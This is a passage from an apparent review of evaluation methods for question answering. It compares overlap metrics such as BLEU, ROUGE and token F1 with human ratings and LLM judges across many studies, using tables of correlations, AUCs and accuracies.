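*Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models* (Risch, Möller and colleagues, 2021) uses three labels for pairs of short answers: dissimilar, approximately similar and equivalent. The middle label covers pairs in which one answer has less detail, such as "Priestley" and "Joseph Priestley". The 942 pairs from SQuAD and 425 from GermanQuAD, a similar German dataset, each contain two people's reference answers to the same question. The 3,658 pairs from NQ-open, a set of questions without accompanying passages, each contain a model's answer and the only reference answer.

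They then split each dataset by whether the two answers share any word, and computed Kendall's tau between scores and labels within each group:

| | SQuAD, some overlap | SQuAD, none | GermanQuAD, some overlap | GermanQuAD, none | NQ-open, some overlap | NQ-open, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 376 | 566 | 288 | 137 | 540 | 3,118 |
| BLEU | 0.16 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |
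| ROUGE-L | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Token F1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Second human labeller | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.57 | – | – |

On SQuAD pairs with some overlap, token F1 agrees with human labels nearly as well as two people agree with each other. A fine-grained score cannot reach a tau of 1 against three labels, because it also ranks pairs that have the same label. BLEU does badly even on these pairs, probably because few short answers share a four-word sequence.

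Token F1 and BLEU are 0 for every pair with no shared words, so they cannot rank these pairs. ROUGE-L would also be 0 if it split the text in the same way, so its small correlations probably come from differences in tokenisation or stemming. People still agreed moderately about these pairs. Some pairs mean the same thing, such as "UV" and "ultraviolet", and others match partially. For example, when the reference for the number of plant species in the Amazon region was "40,000" and the model answered "tens of thousands", the human label was halfway between dissimilar and equivalent.

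These coefficients compare pairs only within a group, so they don't measure how well the metrics separate the two groups. Separating them is often the easiest part of the task, since most wrong answers share no words with the reference.

In NQ-open, 3,118 of the 3,658 pairs (85%) share no words. Token F1 scores all of these at zero, so it cannot rank one pair above the other in 73% of comparisons. The effect on AUC depends on how many of the 3,118 answers are right. If half of the 540 overlapping answers are right, the best possible AUC is 0.94 when 1% of the answers without overlap are also right. It falls to 0.71 when 10% are, because more than half of the right answers are then tied with wrong ones at zero.

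### Token F1 and the BEM classifier

Bulian and colleagues collected 23,260 ratings of 17,655 pairs, each with a reference answer from SQuAD and a model's answer. They used the one-way definition of equivalence, which allows the model's answer to improve on the reference. Two randomly chosen ratings of the same pair agreed 92% of the time.

They also used 9,090 of the labelled pairs to train a classifier called BEM, short for BERT matching. It is based on BERT, an early language model that is tiny by current standards. BEM reads the candidate, the reference and the question, and returns a score for equivalence. These are the results on the test set:

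| | Accuracy, threshold 0.5 | Accuracy, tuned threshold | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 76.0% | 82.9% | 0.69 |
| BEM | 89.7% | 89.8% | 0.79 |
| BEM, made symmetric | 84.6% | – | 0.72 |

About 45% of the test pairs are equivalent. At that share, ignoring ties, a rho of 0.69 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.90, and 0.79 to about 0.96. Token F1 therefore scores an equivalent pair higher than a non-equivalent one roughly nine times out of ten. Tuning the threshold raises token F1's accuracy by seven points. BEM gains almost nothing from tuning because training already fitted its scores to yes/no labels.

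The symmetric version of BEM, which gives the same score in either order, is only slightly better than token F1 with a tuned threshold. Much of BEM's lead on these labels therefore seems to come from treating the candidate and the reference differently, which token F1 cannot do. The lead might be smaller on labels that require equivalence in both directions.

Seeing the question as well as the two answers raised BEM's accuracy only slightly, from 89.3% to 90.7% on answers from one of the models. Pairs like "secondary school" and "secondary school teachers", whose equivalence depends on the question, seem to be rare in SQuAD.

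Bulian and colleagues also conclude that token F1 gives a false impression of gradation. Among pairs with an F1 above zero, the ratio of equivalent to non-equivalent answers is similar at different levels of F1. For example, raters rejected "O notation" as equivalent to "Big O notation", although the pair has an F1 of 0.8. For a question about what a Turing machine emulates, they accepted "a very robust and flexible simplification of a computer" as equivalent to the reference answer "a computer", although the F1 is low.

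This seems to conflict with the tau of 0.50 that Risch and colleagues found for overlapping SQuAD pairs. The labels probably explain part of the difference. Risch and colleagues gave a pair the middle label if one answer had more detail, and extra words also lower the pair's F1. Under the one-way definition, a candidate with useful extra detail counts as fully equivalent, so its low F1 is misleading.

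### How leaving out exact matches changes the result

Bulian and colleagues removed every answer that matched a reference exactly. Any overlap metric gives these equivalent pairs a high score, so leaving them out makes the metrics look worse than they would on a complete set of answers.

Adding one exact match for every pair in the test set would raise token F1's AUC from about 0.90 to 0.97 and its rho from 0.69 to about 0.77, even though token F1 would be no better at recognising paraphrases. The scores would rise because each exact match has an F1 of 1.

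The effect on accuracy can be even larger. Luke, the strongest question-answering model in the study, matched a reference exactly on 89.8% of the SQuAD questions. On its other answers, token F1 with a threshold of 0.5 agreed with the raters 74.6% of the time, and BEM agreed 89.5% of the time. If those rates held for all its other answers and every exact match counted as agreement, overall agreement would be about 97.4% for token F1 and 98.9% for BEM. Whether a formula can replace a judge on such a dataset therefore depends mostly on how often the model matches the reference exactly.

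Token F1 was also less accurate on answers from better models. It agreed with the raters on 79.3% of inexact answers from BiDAF, an older and weaker model, 77.3% from XLNet and 74.6% from Luke. More of the stronger models' inexact answers were equivalent (59% for Luke against 39% for BiDAF), and a threshold of 0.5 wrongly rejects many equivalent answers.

### More than one reference

One way to catch more paraphrases is to collect more references and use the best match. Bulian and colleagues measured the effect by scoring all the answers, including exact matches, first against one reference and then against all the references for that question, which averaged three and went up to six.

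| Model | Token F1, one reference | Token F1, all | BEM, one reference | BEM, all | Human verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 73.3 | 80.8 | 80.4 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| XLNet | 86.6 | 94.2 | 92.1 | 96.0 | 96.7 |
| Luke | 87.3 | 95.0 | 93.0 | 97.0 | 96.8 |

Extra references raised token F1 by about 7.5 points and BEM by about 4. Token F1 underestimated each model's performance by around 10 points with one reference and by about 2 with all references. BEM needs extra references less because it already accepts many alternative wordings, but it still gains from them because some questions have correct answers that differ in meaning from the first reference.

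A handful of references can cover many of the common wordings of a short answer, but a long answer can be worded in far more ways. *MORQA* (2025), a collection of 16,041 expert judgements of answers to medical questions, used automatic metrics to score expert-written answers against other experts' answers. Agreement measured this way was limited, and answers from GPT-4o often scored higher than the experts' own. A low score against several references can therefore be normal even for an expert's answer.

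Additional references can also raise the scores of wrong answers, which need to resemble only one of them. The Reddit questions in *RECOM* have a median of 14 reference replies each and a mean of 56. Every model could match at least one reply fairly well, which raised all the scores and helps explain why they were so close.

### Short references and answers from language models

Language models write their own answers instead of copying spans, so exact matches are much rarer than in the older studies. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) report that Mixtral 8x7B matched the reference exactly in only 0.1% of cases on DROP, a dataset of questions about numbers in a passage. They labelled 1,288 answers from eight models to questions from DROP and three other datasets.

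Balamurali and Cheng (2025), in *Revisiting NLI*, collected labels for 3,000 long-winded answers to questions from five datasets. Three people judged whether each answer matched the reference, and the majority judgment became the label. *ListQA* (2026) tests questions whose answer is a list, and has human labels for 3,313 list elements in answers from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen 3.5. The table below compares the results of these studies with those of Libovický and colleagues, who also tested questions about images.

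| Study | Measure of agreement with people | Overlap metric | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pearson correlation | Token F1, threshold 0.5: 0.40 | 0.65 to 0.85 |
| Balamurali and Cheng | Accuracy | Token F1: 28.5%; ROUGE-L: 28.6% | GPT-4o: 83.6% |
| Libovický and colleagues, text | Correlation with yes/no label | ROUGE-L: 0.48; chrF: 0.59 | Llama 3.3 70B: 0.79 |
| Libovický and colleagues, images | Correlation with yes/no label | ROUGE-L: 0.37; chrF: 0.41 | Llama 3.3 70B: 0.81 |
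| *ListQA* | Accuracy | ROUGE-1, threshold 0.5: 89.3% | GPT-OSS-120B: 92.8% |

The best LLM judge was more accurate than the overlap scores in every case, but by only 3.5 percentage points in one study and by 55 in another. Most of this variation comes from differences in answer length.

Token F1's accuracy of 28.5% is largely due to the threshold of 0.5. The scores that Balamurali and Cheng published imply that about 2,190 of the 3,000 answers matched the reference, so a rule that accepted every answer would have been right 73% of the time. They also imply that token F1 accepted only about 42 of the matching answers and no wrong ones. It rejected so many because F1 is limited when an answer and its reference differ in length. In one of their examples, the reference is "yes", and the model explains that both men are American and concludes that they "are of the same nationality". The test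 shows that the usual threshold fails on long answers, but not how well token F1 ranks them.

In the study by Ho and colleagues, lowering the threshold for token F1 from 0.5 to 0.3 raised its correlation with human labels only a little, from 0.40 to 0.45. At a threshold of 0.8, the correlation was 0.24. The correlation also depended heavily on which model had written the answers. At a threshold of 0.5, it was 0.63 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.24 for Mixtral 8x7B. The correlation for the best judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, varied less, from 0.72 to 0.95. This variation is a problem for comparing models, because token F1 may be a reasonable measure for one model and a poor one for another.

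Overlap metrics do better when the answers are mostly names. Libovický and colleagues say this probably explains the good results on their text questions, whose Czech and Slovak reference answers average about 19 characters. The metric chrF, which counts shared sequences of characters instead of words, agreed with people better than ROUGE-L did. This is probably in part because names change their endings in Czech, Slovak and Ukrainian, so two forms of a name can be different words but share most of their letters.

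A formula comes closest to replacing the judge in *ListQA*, where Cohen's κ with the human labels was 0.735 for ROUGE-1 and 0.793 for the LLM judge. Comparing short list elements avoids most of the difficulty with length, and a factual item can usually be worded in fewer ways than a sentence.

However, a language model isn't always a better judge than a formula. Balamurali and Cheng also tested Llama 3.1 8B, restricting its replies to a single digit. Its accuracy was 56%, and its verdicts had almost no correlation with the human labels. They attribute this to the one-digit limit, which left the model no room to reason, although GPT-4o did well under the same limit.

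### Expert comparisons of long comments

In *IDEAlign*, Nam, Langlois and colleagues (2026) studied whether two comments express the same ideas when no reference text exists. Teachers and language models wrote the comments, which averaged about 140 words, on transcripts of mathematics lessons and on student essays. Since people find it hard to rate this similarity on a scale, experts in each subject saw three comments at a time and picked the one that differed most in content. They made 640 choices for the mathematics comments and 458 for the essay feedback.

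BLEU cannot pick an odd one out directly. Nam and colleagues therefore computed it in both directions for each of the three pairs, took the average, and converted the results into probabilities. For comments A, B and C with pairwise similarities $s_{AB}$, $s_{AC}$ and $s_{BC}$, the probability that C is the odd one out is

$$P(C) = 1 - \frac{s_{AC}+s_{BC}}{s_{AB}+s_{AC}+s_{BC}}.$$

If A and B have a similarity of 0.6 and the other two pairs 0.2 each, P(C) is 0.6, and P(A) and P(B) are 0.2 each. Nam and colleagues then used the Hellinger distance to measure how far these probabilities were from the experts' choices. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. If all the experts choose C, it is $\sqrt{1-\sqrt{P(C)}}$. In that case, giving each comment a probability of one third gives a distance of 0.650.

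| Method | Mathematics comments | Essay feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 0.650 | 0.493 |
| BLEU | 0.650 | 0.449 |
| GPT-4.1, rating pairs | 0.624 | 0.452 |
| GPT-4.1, picking the odd one out | 0.541 | 0.374 |

On the mathematics comments, BLEU did no better than equal probabilities. Nam and colleagues attribute this to a lack of shared wording, since teachers interpret what students said instead of quoting it. The comments' average BLEU score against the transcripts was 0.0004. BLEU did slightly better than equal probabilities on the essay feedback, where the average score was still only 0.0127.

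GPT-4.1 was clearly the best method when it saw all three comments and picked one. It lost most of its lead when it rated the similarity of two comments at a time and its ratings went through the same conversion as BLEU's scores. On the essay feedback, it then only matched BLEU. The conversion may be partly responsible, because it turns three similar ratings into nearly equal probabilities even if their order is right. Still, GPT-4.1's better result when it saw all three comments reflects both a better understanding of the text and the benefit of comparing them all at once, which BLEU cannot do.

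Even the better version of the judge was far from matching the experts. On the mathematics comments, it agreed with the majority choice for 70.6% of the sets that experts found easy and 44.1% of those they found hard. Guessing would get a third right. Nam and colleagues recommend using it to sort material before human review, but not to replace the reviewers.

### Ratings of quality

Some studies ask people how good an answer is instead of whether it matches a reference. Junqueira and Moreira (2026), in *The Inadequacy of Automatic Evaluation Metrics in Question Answering*, had four models answer 50 Portuguese questions about the ocean, the Brazilian coast and climate change. Three native speakers rated each answer from 1 to 5 on several criteria. These are the Spearman correlations with their average ratings:

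| Method | Correctness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| BLEU | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.15 | 0.38 |

The LLM judge is ahead again, but its correlation with correctness is very weak, partly because there was little variation to predict. The average human rating for correctness was 4.63 out of 5, and agreement between raters ranged from slight to moderate. The judge was also given the source passage but no reference. It gave full marks to the answer that the passage did not specify an oil well's location, although the reference named the town. The near-zero correlations are therefore weak evidence about equivalence, since a metric could identify matching answers well and still fail to predict small differences between good ones.

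The ranking of the four models is more informative. The prompt asked for one short sentence. GPT-4o answered concisely and had the highest ROUGE-1 score (0.53) but the lowest human rating for completeness. The Brazilian model Sabiá-3 wrote longer answers and had the lowest ROUGE-1 score (0.43) but the highest human ratings on every criterion. The rank correlation between ROUGE-1 and completeness was −0.8. Here, answers about as brief as the references scored higher on ROUGE-1, while the raters preferred more detail.

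Which overlap metric agrees best with human labels varies by dataset. BLEU did far worse than ROUGE-L on the short answers of Risch and colleagues. In *MobQA* (2025), a set of questions about records of people's movements, BLEU had a modest positive correlation with human ratings of free-form answers, while ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L had weak or negative correlations. LLM judges agreed with people much better than any of these three metrics did.

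Overlap scores can also predict human ratings well when the raters work from the reference. In *BenGER* (2026), people graded 45 solutions to German legal problems using a rubric based on the reference solution. Their grades had a correlation of 0.70 with BLEU and 0.68 with ROUGE.

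## Overlap scores against LLM judges' labels

Researchers can also test an overlap metric against the LLM judge it would replace, by checking how well the metric's scores predict the judge's labels. This requires no human grading, so the test can cover thousands of answers, but it treats the judge's mistakes as correct labels.

*A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed how 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text decided whether an answer was correct. An LLM judge was used in 26 papers and an overlap metric in 19. Of the 61 papers that used an automatic method, only 14 checked it against human labels.

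### ROUGE and BLEU against GPT-4o-mini

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) directly tests overlap scores against an LLM judge's labels, although its main purpose was to re-score methods for detecting wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answered about 11,600 questions from NQ-Open, SQuAD and TriviaQA. GPT-4o-mini received each question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and labelled the model's answer "correct", "incorrect" or "refuse". Refusals counted as incorrect.

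The models answered once with only an instruction to be brief (zero-shot) and once with five example questions and answers in the prompt (few-shot). These are the AUCs against the judge's labels, averaged over the three question sets:

| | Llama, zero-shot | Llama, few-shot | Mistral, zero-shot | Mistral, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.878 | 0.921 | 0.825 | 0.878 |
| BLEU | 0.624 | 0.536 | 0.682 | 0.627 |
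| BERTScore | 0.769 | 0.848 | 0.730 | 0.770 |
| UniEval | 0.830 | 0.933 | 0.706 | 0.801 |

BERTScore compares vectors that BERT computes for the words, and UniEval is a model trained to evaluate text. Both can in principle recognise a paraphrase. ROUGE-L still ranked the answers better than BERTScore in all four columns and better than UniEval in three.

The wrong answers were real attempts at the same questions, so the test was not artificially easy. But most of the questions ask for a short fact, which suits overlap metrics.

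The five examples raised ROUGE-L's AUC, probably because they taught the models to answer in the same format as the references. They lowered BLEU's AUC, almost to chance for Llama. The answers in the examples are one or two words long, like "Paris", which is too short for BLEU-4.

BLEU was useless as a yes-or-no classifier on the zero-shot answers. For Llama, it flagged 98% of the answers that the judge labelled wrong, but only 54% of the answers it flagged had that label. Calling every answer wrong would have done equally well, because the judge labelled 54% of all Llama's answers wrong.

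### The threshold of 0.3

ROUGE-L ranks these answers well, but a ranking is not a verdict. *The Illusion of Progress* follows earlier work in counting an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score is at least 0.3. The share of answers that pass is often far below the share that the judge accepts:

| | NQ-Open: ROUGE-L | NQ-Open: judge | TriviaQA: ROUGE-L | TriviaQA: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, zero-shot | 7.8% | 39.0% | 29.0% | 64.8% |
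| Mistral, few-shot | 20.9% | 35.8% | 53.8% | 69.7% |
| Llama, zero-shot | 24.2% | 43.2% | 58.8% | 71.1% |
| Llama, few-shot | 28.1% | 29.2% | 63.7% | 69.4% |

On Mistral's zero-shot answers to NQ-Open, ROUGE-L rejected at least 80% of the answers that the judge accepted. This figure is a minimum because it assumes that the judge also accepted every answer ROUGE-L accepted. On Llama's few-shot answers to the same questions, ROUGE-L and the judge accepted almost equal shares, though not necessarily the same answers.

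Much of the difference arises because a mismatch in length between the candidate and the reference caps ROUGE-L F1. With a one-word reference, any candidate of six or more words scores below 0.3. In one example, the reference for the year *Pride and Prejudice* was written is "1813". The model answers correctly with a 12-word sentence that gives the author and the date, but the answer scores 0.15 and fails.

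A threshold of 0.1 would accept it, along with any answer of up to 19 words that contains a one-word reference. Ilia and Aziz found that this lower threshold works much better. They collected human labels for Llama 3.1 8B's answers to 100 TriviaQA questions and compared automatic methods by their F1 score as classifiers. ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.1 was in the top group, together with GPT-5.4-mini and Llama 3.1 8B as judges. With a threshold of 0.3 it was in the middle group, and BLEU with a threshold of 0.6 was in the bottom group. The order of the methods changed with the dataset and the answering model, so 0.1 is not always a safe choice.

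Lowering the threshold cannot fix every error. The wrong answer "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes" and passes at either threshold. "Elevation" scores 0 against "relief", although either is a correct answer to what a topographic map shows. *ListQA* describes the same two kinds of conflict between ROUGE and its judge. The judge accepted "championship game" for "title game" and rejected items that matched the reference except for a wrong year.

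*The Illusion of Progress* also includes a human check, which looks much worse for ROUGE than the AUCs do. Three people graded 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open questions. The positive class is a wrong answer, so precision is the share of flagged answers that were wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that were flagged:

| | Precision | Recall | Agreement | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged |
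|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, threshold 0.3 | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.142 | 67 of 70 | 100 of 130 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.723 | 67 of 70 | 24 of 130 |

The counts in the last two columns follow from the published rates, and they reproduce both agreement figures exactly if "agreement" means Cohen's κ. According to one passage in the paper, ROUGE has high precision and misses many wrong answers, but the table and the abstract indicate that it caught nearly all the wrong answers and rejected most of the right ones.

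These agreement figures do not describe ordinary data, because the researchers chose the 200 answers to feature conflicts between ROUGE and the judge. The judge accepted 109 of them (55%), compared with 36% to 39% of all Mistral's answers to NQ-Open. The sample therefore contains too many answers that the judge accepts and ROUGE rejects. A second reason the low κ is compatible with a good AUC is that 100 of ROUGE's 103 errors were rejections of right answers, and a different threshold would change these verdicts without changing the ranking that AUC measures.

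### Comparing sampled answers with each other

*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) estimates uncertainty by comparing every pair among 16 sampled answers to a question. These comparisons make up 120 of the 136 judgements needed per question. The study tested whether token F1 can replace an LLM judge in these comparisons, while an LLM judge still decided which answers were correct.

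The comparison did not measure how often token F1 and the judge agreed about a pair. It measured how well the resulting uncertainty estimate separated questions that the model usually got right from those it usually got wrong. The figures below are for Llama 3.1 8B without further training, so only the method of grouping the answers differs:

| Question set | AUROC, grouped by LLM judge | AUROC, grouped by token F1 | Share of the judge's lead over chance kept |
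|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.705 | 0.668 | 82% |
| TriviaQA | 0.842 | 0.793 | 86% |
| NQ-Open | 0.736 | 0.699 | 84% |
| MS MARCO | 0.706 | 0.609 | 53% |

HotpotQA's answers are short names and facts, and token F1 does nearly as well as an LLM judge on them. MS MARCO, a set of search engine questions, has full-sentence answers, so token F1 probably puts paraphrases of the same answer in different groups, which makes the model look less certain than it is.

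The study also trained models to give consistent answers when they are right, using either the judge or token F1 to compare answers in training and testing. Replacing the judge with token F1 lowered the average AUROC by 0.023 for Llama and by 0.062 for Mistral. On MS MARCO alone, the drop was 0.131 for Mistral and 0.149 for Qwen 2.5 7B. For Llama on NQ-Open, token F1 did slightly better than the judge.

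The researchers chose the token F1 threshold that best matched the judge's verdicts, so token F1 was not independent of the judge in this test. The threshold was 0.5 for Llama and Mistral and 0.8 for Qwen. Replacing the judge with token F1 may therefore still require some judge labels for each new model. The tests cover only short-answer questions, and the paper notes that code and long answers would need a judge suited to longer outputs.

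### German legal exams

Overlap metrics do unexpectedly well on some much longer texts. In *BenGER*, the benchmark of German legal problems, BLEU and ROUGE had correlations of 0.70 and 0.68 with human grades. *BenGER* also compares these metrics with an LLM judge on a far larger scale. GPT-5.4-mini graded more than 13,000 answers from 12 models. For exam cases, it received the case, the reference solution and the candidate answer, and gave up to 100 points under a rubric with ten criteria. This grade does not measure equivalence to the reference, since a different but defensible solution can also earn full marks.

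| Questions | Average length of answers | BLEU | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 new exam cases | 1,400 words | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| 581 published exam cases | 1,600 words | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| 531 short questions | 90 words | 0.13 | 0.25 |

The figures are Pearson correlations with the judge's scores. *BenGER* attributes the good results on exam cases to the strict form of German legal exams. A student states the rule, defines its terms, applies them to the facts and draws a conclusion, so good solutions cite the same statutes and share many phrases.

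The short questions require a "yes" or "no" with a brief explanation. A correct decision is worth 40 of the 100 points, and a wrong one also limits the points for the rest. As in the drug example, changing one word can therefore make an answer lose most of its points, which probably helps explain the low correlations.

*LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) reports weak correlations between BLEU and ROUGE scores and human ratings of how relevant legal answers were. The correlations ranged from 0.05 to 0.13 on a private dataset and from 0.14 to 0.23 on LegalBench, a public collection of legal tasks.

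*BenGER* points out that its human reviewers worked from the reference solution, so any valid grader's grades should show some correlation with the metrics. Solution length also contributes to the correlations, which became weaker but did not disappear when the researchers controlled for it.

They also checked whether the judge favors text that resembles the reference. For each of the 45 solutions that people had graded, they subtracted the average human grade from the judge's score. The difference correlated at −0.54 with BLEU and −0.44 with ROUGE, so the judge's scores tended to be lower, relative to the human grades, for solutions with more overlap. This is evidence against a strong bias toward reference-like wording. It is weaker evidence of a bias against such wording, because the correlation would also be negative if the judge merely used a narrower range of scores than the reviewers.

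### Answers pooled from different models

The correlations in the table above pool answers from 12 models of very different ability. GPT-5.4 averaged 66.6 points on the new exam cases and Llama 4 averaged 37.8. If stronger models also use more of the reference's vocabulary, ROUGE can correlate highly with the judge's scores without distinguishing a model's good answers from its bad ones.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Imagine a "metric" that ignores the text and gives every answer the average judge score of the model that wrote it. Its correlation with the individual scores is

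$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\text{variance between the models' averages}}{\text{total variance of the scores}}}.$$

Knowing only which model wrote an answer would predict its score about as well as ROUGE does, and somewhat better on the published exam cases. Based on the averages and confidence intervals in *BenGER*, predicting scores this way would give a correlation of about 0.68 for the new exam cases, 0.61 for the published ones and 0.21 for the short questions. The correlations for ROUGE are 0.69, 0.52 and 0.25.

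ROUGE also seems to carry some information about individual solutions. People wrote 220 solutions to the new exam cases, so differences between models cannot inflate the correlations here. ROUGE had a correlation of 0.61 with the judge's scores for the 65 solutions written without AI and 0.37 for the 155 written with its help. For BLEU, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.27. These groups still mix 15 cases and writers with different levels of training, so the correlations may partly reflect those differences.

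*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) compared several metrics with an LLM judge on 4,500 outputs from nine models. As in the tests by Libovický and colleagues, ROUGE-L did much better on averages than on single outputs, with a Spearman correlation with the judge of 0.93 for the nine models' averages and 0.52 for single outputs. BLEU-1 correlated weakly with the judge on both, at 0.22 for the averages and 0.06 for single outputs.

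*The Illusion of Progress* avoids this problem by reporting AUCs separately for Llama and Mistral. A metric that depended only on which model wrote an answer would give all of one model's answers the same score, so its AUC for each model would be 0.5.

### How well judges agree with people and with each other

For short factual answers, an LLM judge is a fairly good standard. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) used a DeepSeek model to compare answers with references for Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many subjects. One researcher checked 127 answers, set aside three as too ambiguous, and agreed with the judge on 120 of the other 124. The judge also correctly labelled 195 of 200 answers constructed so that half were equivalent to the reference.

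People do not agree perfectly about such answers either. Ilia and Aziz had two people label the same answers, and κ was 0.88 on TriviaQA but 0.75 on ambiguous questions. In *The Illusion of Progress*, a human check on answers chosen to be contentious found a κ of 0.80 between annotators and 0.72 between the judge and the human labels. So when a judge disagrees with one set of human labels, another person would sometimes have agreed with the judge.

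Agreement is lower when the task is grading a long text. In *BenGER*, GPT-5.4-mini's scores correlated at 0.76 with the average human grade for 30 solutions written by people, but at only 0.64 for 15 written by language models. On those 15, BLEU and ROUGE did slightly better than the judge, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.68. The sample is far too small to show that they are better than the judge, because the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.70 from 15 solutions runs from about 0.3 to 0.9.

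*BenGER* also tested whether a judge could replace a reviewer. To pass, the judge's grades had to be about as close to the other reviewers' grades as those of the reviewer it would replace. GPT-5.4-mini passed for three of the five reviewers on the human-written solutions and for none of them on the solutions from language models. Each reviewer had graded at most 21 human-written solutions, so these results are tentative. They still matter for the comparison with overlap metrics, because nearly all of the judge's labels in *BenGER* are for answers from language models.

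*Deep Assessment of Code Review Generation Approaches* (2025) found similar limits when it compared automatic scores with human ratings of generated code review comments. Spearman's rho with the human ratings was 0.47 for ChatGPT and 0.49 for DeepSeek-Coder, versus 0.22 for BLEU and 0.25 for ROUGE. The LLM judges' correlations were about twice as high, but they were still below 0.5, so both methods are weak substitutes for human raters.

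Repeating a judge's prompt doesn't check its accuracy, because a judge can give consistent scores that are wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models rate 300 answers from GPT-2, an early language model, three times each. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the average human rating and were 23 points too high on a 100-point scale. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same score all three times for 92.3% of the answers, and its correlation with the human ratings was 0.340. Neither model saw a reference answer, which probably contributed to the low correlations.

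LLM judges can rank answers similarly but disagree about which ones pass. *BenGER* had six models grade the same solutions to the new exam cases. Their rankings of the 12 systems were very similar, with a Spearman correlation of 0.92 to 0.97 between GPT-5.4-mini and each of the other five. But the share of solutions that got the 50 points needed to pass ranged from 58% with Claude Opus 4.7 as judge to 88% with Qwen3.5-397B. A ROUGE threshold tuned to reproduce the verdicts of one of these two judges would therefore be wrong for the other, even though ROUGE would look almost equally good at ranking the systems by either judge's scores.

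Model size matters less when the answers are short. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) compared Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 235 billion parameters as judges. Their accuracy differed by 1.4% on average. The smaller model was usually stricter, particularly in rejecting subtle rewordings.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) raises a more basic objection to using judges as a standard in studies of whether language models all give similar answers to open-ended prompts. Citing earlier work, it argues that judges prefer text that resembles their own, and that their ratings change with the prompt's wording and the choice of judge. Using one language model to rate the similarity of others' outputs is therefore circular. The paper recommends collecting human judgements of similarity first, then testing which measures agree with them, including simple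 measures of shared vocabulary. The objection is weaker for factual answers with a reference, where the DeepSeek judge got 97.5% of the constructed answers right.

### How errors in the labels change the result

Noise in the labels limits the correlation that any metric can reach, even one that measures the right thing perfectly. If $R$ is the reliability of the grades, meaning the share of their variance that reflects real differences between the answers, then the highest possible correlation is

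$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{R}.$$

In *BenGER*, the estimated reliability was 0.63 for one reviewer's grades and 0.84 for the average of three reviewers' grades. The highest correlations a metric could be expected to reach with these grades are the square roots of those values, about 0.79 and 0.92. BLEU's correlation of 0.70 with the average grade should therefore be compared with 0.92, not 1. Dividing 0.70 by 0.92 gives 0.76, an estimate of what the correlation would be if the grades had no random error.

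The judge's scores are much more repeatable than a reviewer's. When GPT-5.4-mini graded the same solutions three times, its scores typically varied by 3.5 points, while the scores of all the solutions had a standard deviation of about 15 points. This gives a reliability of 0.95, which limits a metric's correlation with the judge to 0.97. A metric can therefore correlate better with a judge than with a single person just because the judge's scores contain less random variation. The calculation counts any mistake the judge makes every time as a real difference between the answers.

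For yes/no labels, the effect on AUC is equally simple if the judge's errors have nothing to do with the overlap score. Let $a$ be the share of non-equivalent pairs among those that the judge labels equivalent, and $b$ the share of equivalent pairs among those that it labels non-equivalent. Then

$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{measured}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-a-b)\left(\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{true}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

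Errors in the judge's labels pull the AUC towards 0.5. If $a$ is the share of accepted answers that are wrong and $b$ is the share of rejected answers that are right, even a perfect metric can reach only $1-(a+b)/2$. With 2.5% errors on each side, about the DeepSeek judge's rate on constructed answers, the limit is 0.975, and a measured AUC of 0.878 would correspond to a true AUC of 0.90. In the human check of *The Illusion of Progress*, 3 of the 109 answers that the judge accepted were wrong, and 24 of the 91 that it rejected were right. Those error rates would lower the limit to 0.85, but they are higher than in ordinary data because the check used contentious answers.

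The assumption that the judge's errors are unrelated to overlap is doubtful. If a judge tends to reject unusual rewordings, as the smaller Qwen3 model did, it wrongly rejects the same equivalent answers that overlap metrics miss, so the metrics agree with the judge more often than with the correct labels.

In the earlier example, a fifth of the right answers and half of the wrong ones share no words with the reference, so the AUC cannot exceed 0.85. Suppose there are 100 answers of each kind, and the judge rejects half of the 20 right answers without overlap but labels all the others correctly. It then labels 90 answers right, of which 10 have no overlap, and 110 wrong, of which 60 have none. The highest possible AUC against the judge's labels is 0.92, so the judge's ten errors make the metric look better although its scores have not changed.

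## Controlled rewrites that separate wording from meaning

Agreement with human or LLM labels shows how often an overlap metric is right, but not why. In ordinary data, wrong answers tend to differ from right ones in wording, length and meaning together, so a metric that responds only to wording can still do well. Controlled rewrites separate these causes. Researchers change a text's meaning while keeping most of its words, or change its words while keeping its meaning, and see which way the score moves. Besides the failures on negation and paraphrase, Kané, Kocyigit and colleagues (2019) warned in *Towards Neural Similarity Evaluators* that BLEU and ROUGE can give high scores to scrambled sentences that make no sense.

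### Scrambled sentences

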